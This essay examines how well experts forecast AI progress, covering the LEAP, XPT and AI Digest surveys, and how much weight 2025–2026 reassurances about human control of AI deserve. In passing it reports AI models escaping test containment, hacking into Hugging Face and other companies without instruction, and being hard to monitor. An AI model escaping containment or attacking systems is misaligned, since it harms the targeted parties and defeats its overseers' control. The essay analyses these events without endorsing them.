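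The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts'.

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Experts had given such an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In the ordinary sense of the words, it happened twice, both times more than a year before that deadline.

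A rough calculation suggests that the typical expert expected AI to make little difference in the near term. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implies about a 4% chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' figures were 10% and 20%, so they could have reached almost the same numbers by ignoring AI. The match may be a coincidence, because some experts lowered their answers for other reasons.

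One of those other reasons was the strict rules for resolving the question. It resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution exists and a panel of five mathematicians confirms that AI helped substantially. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to run LEAP, explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because the two-year rule made that date nearly impossible. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, largely because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

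If LEAP follows the prize rules, a proof published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028. The 2027 question will then resolve "no", giving the experts' 10% forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.01. On the ordinary reading, the question resolves "yes" and the same forecast scores 0.81. Even the 2030 question might resolve "no", because the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success, was awarded more than seven years after the solution.

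LEAP's wording doesn't mention the prize, so a lenient judge might not wait that long. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. The Navier–Stokes proof has a further complication, a loophole that the Riemann proof lacks. Scientific American noted that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but not as many experts imagine it, because the proof relies on an outside force.

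Even a precise criterion can therefore mix two predictions, in this case one about what AI can do and one about how fast a committee works. Someone who gave 2% might have thought AI was very bad at mathematics, or might, like Mayland, have read the rules and taken the committee's pace into account. Readers can tell which from LEAP's written explanations, but couldn't from the number alone.

The first reports on another LEAP question misled readers in a different way. They said that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. But the question had asked experts what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030. An expert could have answered 23% while being sure that the scenario wouldn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after a reader objected.

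### A good year for benchmark forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast what would happen during 2025. Its 421 respondents differed greatly from the experts of the 2010s. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

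| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
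| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the only benchmark forecast that was far off was the one for Cybench. Respondents had recent scores to extrapolate from and were forecasting only a year ahead. This gives some support to the feedback explanation, although people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

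The Cybench error is an odd fit with the view that commercial interest explains forecasts. Many respondents reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny, but the companies published them.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey quoted revenue of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion from the correct figure, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. Some respondents overestimated public concern, expecting job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public worry within the year.

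The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. They thought the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy were more likely than not to rise, and both did. These ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, but they are more relevant to control than most benchmarks are.

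### Is 2050 a reasonable date?

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists when most of them would agree that general AI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The milestone requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by about 2057.

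The best argument for a late date is that AI must outperform people in every profession to meet the milestone. Outperforming lawyers, programmers and accountants would not be enough if people still did better in one other profession. Epoch AI's trials of AI on its own staff's work also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to replacing an office worker. And experts can reasonably be unsure how long the last few tasks will take, since nobody has experience of automating every task.

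However, the same survey contained a short-range forecast that already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress before it closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

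The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and had already begun to raise its estimate of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average expectation for 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06.

Sceptics' forecasts were most accurate about cars and robots, but the milestone leaves out physical work, which weakens the case for 2050. The forecasting record is a reason to put more weight on the panel's earlier dates, such as its 25% chance of reaching the milestone by 2039, but it is not enough to determine which year is right.

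### Too slow on software, too fast on machines and habits

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, code and text, both in the 2016 survey and in newer exercises. One exception is SWE-Bench Verified, where the AI Digest's respondents predicted a slightly higher score than AI achieved.

Forecasters have more often expected change too soon in machines that move and in people's habits. Car executives did so in 2017 with self-driving cars, and the AI Digest's respondents did so with public worry about AI. AI revenue is an exception. Although it depends on people adopting a product, it grew far faster than a group of AI enthusiasts had predicted, probably because software is so much easier to adopt than a robotaxi.

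Forecasts about driverless cars will test whether this pattern continues. LEAP's median expert expects them to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland expects 2.2%. He says AI gains new abilities quickly but they spread slowly, as companies deal with one city's rules after another. If his forecast is closer, experts will have repeated the car executives' mistake on a smaller scale.

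### Does skill at forecasting capabilities carry over to control?

XPT gives little reason to think that people who were right about AI's abilities are also better at predicting whether humans will stay in control. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A link may still exist, because few of the questions were about AI and the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy that a weak link would have been hard to detect.

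In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which group is right, because both forecasts make that outcome likely. If the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over the rest of the century, its probability is about 97%, compared with nearly 100% under the sceptics' forecast.

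Forecasters can be skilled, but their skill may not carry over to questions unlike those they were tested on. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The same doubt applies to AI systems. They probably match superforecasters on a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional questions.

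Human control of AI depends partly on technical matters, such as whether training makes a model accept shutdown, and partly on what companies and governments do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-praised set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. The technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A forecaster could be excellent at projecting test scores and still be unable to predict whether a company will pause when its staff are worried.

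Capability forecasts still have some bearing on control, because someone who underestimates how well a model can hack will probably underestimate how strong its containment has to be. The AI Digest's respondents made their largest benchmark error on hacking, which models used the following year to break out of tests and into other companies' computers. A poor record on capabilities is therefore a reason to discount a person's confidence about control. A good record is a weaker reason to trust it, because someone can predict when a model will be able to escape without knowing whether anyone will have secured the test.

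## How much weight should today's reassurances get?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. This was a promise, whereas Eric Horvitz was making a prediction when he told the BBC in 2015 that people would not lose control of AI. A promise is evidence of what a company intends, but AI models can act in ways their developer didn't intend, as OpenAI's models presumably did when they attacked Hugging Face.

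The mistakes and omissions of the 2010s suggest six questions to put to anyone who offers a reassurance now:

- What exactly is the claim, and is it a prediction, a promise or an aim?
- By when should it come true, or how long should it hold?
- How probable does the speaker think it is?
- Does it rest on distance, motive or safeguards?
- What would show that it was wrong?
- Who could check, apart from the speaker?

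Horvitz's remark would have done badly on this test because he gave no date, no probability and no sign of what would change his mind. He did make clear that he was relying on safeguards.

### Promises, aims and predictions

Altman and Brockman's post for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They think good motives might not be enough, whereas Zador and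 LeCun argued in 2019 that a machine with no motive to resist would stay under human command.

Dario Amodei's statement of 25 November is mostly about what ought to happen. He was answering an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), about a view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Constantin, 2026,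 *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

Governments have used similar language. China's account of the November talks between Presidents Trump and Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Few people would object to that aim, but it does not specify which systems it covers or what either government would do if a company lost control of one.

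In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They argued that this would take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, and expected AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan kept the main idea, that people and organisations change slowly and will set the pace of change. But they qualified their reassurance by calling for serious reform of institutions and saying that society's resilience to AI's risks was the most neglected defence.

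Yann LeCun has barely qualified his reassurances. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called the incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Eleven days later in Seoul, he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. According to a Korean news report, he also said that developing AI is safer than building a jet if proper safety standards are in place (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

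The table also includes the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Rests on | What would show it wrong or broken | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | People can stay in control of AI without drastic policies | Slow adoption, safeguards | Serious losses of control that ordinary rules fail to prevent | Anyone, but slowly |
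| Anthropic, August 2026 | No need to pause while safeguards hold | Safeguards | A serious escape past those safeguards | Mostly Anthropic |
| LeCun, October 2026 | Incidents are "totally preventable" | Safeguards, motive | Escapes from well-designed containment | Developers and outside testers |
| LeCun, October 2026 | AI cannot suddenly become able to rule people | Distance | A sudden leap in ability | Anyone, perhaps too late |
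| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Institutions will set the pace of change | Slow adoption | Society changing as fast as AI's abilities | Anyone with economic data |
| China's account, November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | None given | Nothing specified | Nobody yet |
| Amodei, November 2026 | AI should not govern people | None needed, since it is an aim | Anthropic supporting such a handover | The public |
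| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Better no superintelligence than one that takes away human control | Safeguards | OpenAI building one without adequate safeguards | Mostly OpenAI |

None of the claims in the table has a date by which it can be judged. The only number is LeCun's zero, and he was describing how worried he felt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had not tried to quantify probabilities and said they were describing the median outcome. That is useful for planning a career, but planning for a disaster requires knowing about outcomes worse than the median, and a forecaster can be right about the median without addressing them.

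### Distance gives way to safeguards

The heads of the leading AI companies have largely stopped reassuring the public that general AI is far away. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting, based on the company's internal results, that AI will be improving itself within a few years. A company that believes this has to argue instead that its safeguards will work.

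Other researchers still argued that the risk was far off when Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. The survey's statements match the three arguments of the 2010s quite closely.

| Statement | Argument | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Distance | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
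| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Motive | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | Safeguards | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |

The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The distance argument was still the most popular by a small margin, even though Field set a fairly high bar for AGI, defining it as a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey may exaggerate the gap between the groups. It also predates the break-ins and proofs of 2026.

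Respondents who thought AI would be just a tool also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Someone who accepts all three arguments may therefore have one general outlook rather than three separate reasons for confidence. But 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many people who found a reassuring argument convincing still wanted researchers to take those risks seriously.

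Narayanan and Kapoor make a newer kind of distance argument. They expect the long delay to come after a technology is invented, while hospitals, courts and companies work out how to use it. The history of driverless cars supports them. But the argument is incomplete when applied to control, because a model can break into a computer before anyone has adopted it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face bypassed every institution that would have slowed an ordinary product. This may be why Kapoor and colleagues now emphasize resilience so much, since it would limit the damage whether or not anyone had adopted the model.

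LeCun still uses all three arguments, but his recent version of the safeguards argument is hard to reconcile with his old one. In 2019 he trusted competent designers to build in protections. He now says that the isolated environments in which companies tested their models were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right, and if so, his earlier confidence in designers was misplaced. He also told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". They were pursuing assigned tasks, but OpenAI reported that nobody had told its models to target Hugging Face.

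A reassurance based on safeguards also goes out of date faster than one based on general AI being far off. If general AI really is 50 years away, that reassurance applies to every model released in the meantime. But safeguards that contain one model may fail with the next, so the developer has to make the case again for each new model.

### Which claims can be tested

The most testable claim in these statements is a modest one from Kapoor and colleagues. They think AI does much better on tasks with easily verified answers than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. To measure this, they have AI agents attempt long, messy projects, including original AI research, and ask experts to review the results. In the first round, the reviewers rejected the agents' papers outright. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, so anyone can see if and when the reviewers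 accept a paper.

Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks offered no such test in the 2010s when they spoke of centuries. The researchers designed this test themselves, though, and if AI passed it, their larger claim about institutions could still be right. But a pass would remove one reason for thinking that AI can't soon take over AI research.

OpenAI's proposal could become nearly as testable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants to use perplexity as its metric, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If developers agreed on a floor, anyone could check published scores to see whether a model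 had gone below it.

So far they have not agreed on one. The post does not set a first limit, name anyone to check that companies keep to it, or propose a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI presents the post as a starting point, but it was accurate as of early December.

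Perplexity may also be the wrong thing to limit because, like most of Oren Etzioni's canaries, it does not measure hacking ability. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger. But in September, Mowshowitz was already calling it alarming how hard OpenAI's own model, Astra, was to monitor, so a threshold based on monitoring might require OpenAI to stop something it has already built.

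"Totally preventable" is hard to test because, after any escape, LeCun could reply that the containment had been badly designed and cite the escape as evidence. The September escape at OpenAI counted against him only if the company's new barriers were good. He could make the claim testable by saying in advance what good containment consists of. If a model then escaped from a system that met his description, he would be wrong.

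Amodei named some limits he would accept. He thinks companies may need to restrict how autonomously AI builds its successors, since abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control or adapt to. His company, Anthropic, has said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. That figure doesn't show that Claude was working too autonomously, since people may have reviewed all the code. But Amodei didn't say how much autonomy would be too much, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to that limit.

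According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". That is a good test for other companies. The slogans are interchangeable, and Altman had also called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea" that month. Companies differ in what they give up. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic lost time by delaying its next model. Such actions deserve more weight than a statement, although a pause that follows an escape is weaker evidence of foresight than one that precedes any trouble.

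It also matters which people stay in control. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace human workers. A few executives could keep perfect control of an AI system while everyone else had none. That would count as "human control" in the engineers' sense, but not in the sense most listeners would assume.

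### Adjusting confidence by a track record

Suppose a company says it is 95% sure its containment will hold for the next year. You have no other information about its containment, but you know how earlier claims of this kind turned out. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Say that people made ten comparable claims with similar confidence, and six held. The simplest estimate for the next claim is 60%, but with so few cases that is a little too trusting of the exact count. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, corrects for this. If s claims out of n held, then

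chance that the next one holds = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming at the outset that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which here gives (6 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 58%, far below the company's 95%.

The 58% is a starting point that evidence about the company itself can change. Suppose its containment passes an outside audit that sound containment is three times as likely to pass as unsound containment. The odds that the containment is sound were 7 to 5 before the audit. Passing triples them to 21 to 5, or about 81%. Getting from 58% back to 95% would take evidence about 14 times as likely to appear if the containment is sound as if it isn't. A company that wants people to believe its 95% should be able to produce that evidence.

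The answer also depends on which earlier claims count as comparable, and on whether they were really separate.

| Earlier claims (illustrative) | Held | Chance the next one holds | 90% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate claims about containment | 6 of 10 | 58% | 35% to 80% |
| The same ten, if each speaker had a partner who repeated the claim | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27% to 85% |
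| Ten claims that no model would ever leave its test | 2 of 10 | 25% | 8% to 47% |
| Ten claims that people would not lose control for good | 10 of 10 | 92% | 76% to 99.5% |
| The same ten, treated as one claim | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22% to 97% |

Copying hardly affects the estimate in the second row, though it widens the range. It changes the estimate in the last row much more. Ten people who each said in 2015 that humanity would not permanently lose control would all be right or all be wrong. Counting them as one success instead of ten lowers the estimate from 92% to 67% and makes the range so wide that it is almost useless. The panels and reports of the 2010s shared members and sources, so they had some of this problem even when they discussed different things.

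The choice of comparison matters even more. Using the same rule and making no arithmetical mistake, a sceptic could choose claims about escapes and get 25%, while an optimist could choose claims about lasting loss of control and get 92%. The comparison should match the severity of the new claim, so a promise that a model will stay inside its test should be compared with the third row, and a promise that humanity will stay in charge with the last two. It is also best to choose the comparison before counting.

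### Why the record might teach nothing

Some people would reject the whole exercise, and they have several good arguments.

The record contains too few claims to show whom to trust. Only four predictions had deadlines that expired before December 2026: two reassurances, both right, and two warnings or early forecasts, both wrong. Laplace's rule gives the next reassurance a 75% chance of being right and the next warning 25%, but the ranges around those estimates, 37% to 98% and 2% to 63%, overlap a great deal. A small record can still show that extreme confidence is unjustified. To justify 99% confidence from a track record alone, a person would need 98 successes in 98 attempts, and no one who talks about controlling AI has anything like that.

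A second argument is that hindsight affects which claims get chosen for grading. After the break-ins of 2026, LeCun's remark about carmakers and brakes looks like an important claim about containment. If the year's trouble had come from a different source, his remark might have seemed like a throwaway comment, and some other remark would have looked foolish. A fixed rule about which statements to include reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide which sentence of a long interview to grade. The best way to limit the problem for statements from 2025 and 2026 is to write down now what would count against them.

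The technology has also changed. Speakers in the 2010s were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Developers can now put a real model in a simulated network and count how often it misbehaves, and such results should outweigh any tally of old quotations. But this objection to relying on the old record is much weaker for claims about superintelligence, which nobody has been able to test. Altman and Brockman are in roughly Horvitz's position, talking about a machine far more capable than the ones in front of them.

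Tom Dietterich, who wrote with Horvitz in 2015, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he said he doubted that most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". If they were guessing, we could learn little from a poor record about what a careful analyst could have foreseen. His doubt is fair, but a claim of "zero concerns" needs careful analysis as much as an estimated 10% chance of extinction does. Dietterich wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit in detail, and a company that publishes such an assessment deserves more trust than one that publishes a slogan.

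In a 2017 Scientific American article, Michael Shermer challenged the people who warned about AI by citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". He argued that people have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong, so there is little reason to take the latest prediction seriously.

The usual reply is that if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody, including Shermer, would have been alive to count it.

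This reply is good but incomplete. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, if humanity had survived a long period of danger, that would be some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The reply also covers only disasters that leave no one to record them, whereas a lasting loss of control might leave billions of people alive, some of whom would know that the warnings had been right.

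A better answer to Shermer is that his comparison is too broad. Most of the failed predictions were about things other than AI, and many had no evidence behind them. Warnings about particular machines from people who understand them have a better record. For example, the night before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters argued against launching it in the cold.

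Even on Shermer's own terms, the failure of every past apocalyptic prediction doesn't mean the next one has no chance of coming true. If a hundred have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%. If a thousand have failed, it gives about 0.1%. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the risk from AI, because the rule gives a street preacher's prediction the same weight as a safety engineer's. But LeCun chose aircraft as his standard of safety, and a 1% chance of losing everything would be far too high for an airline.
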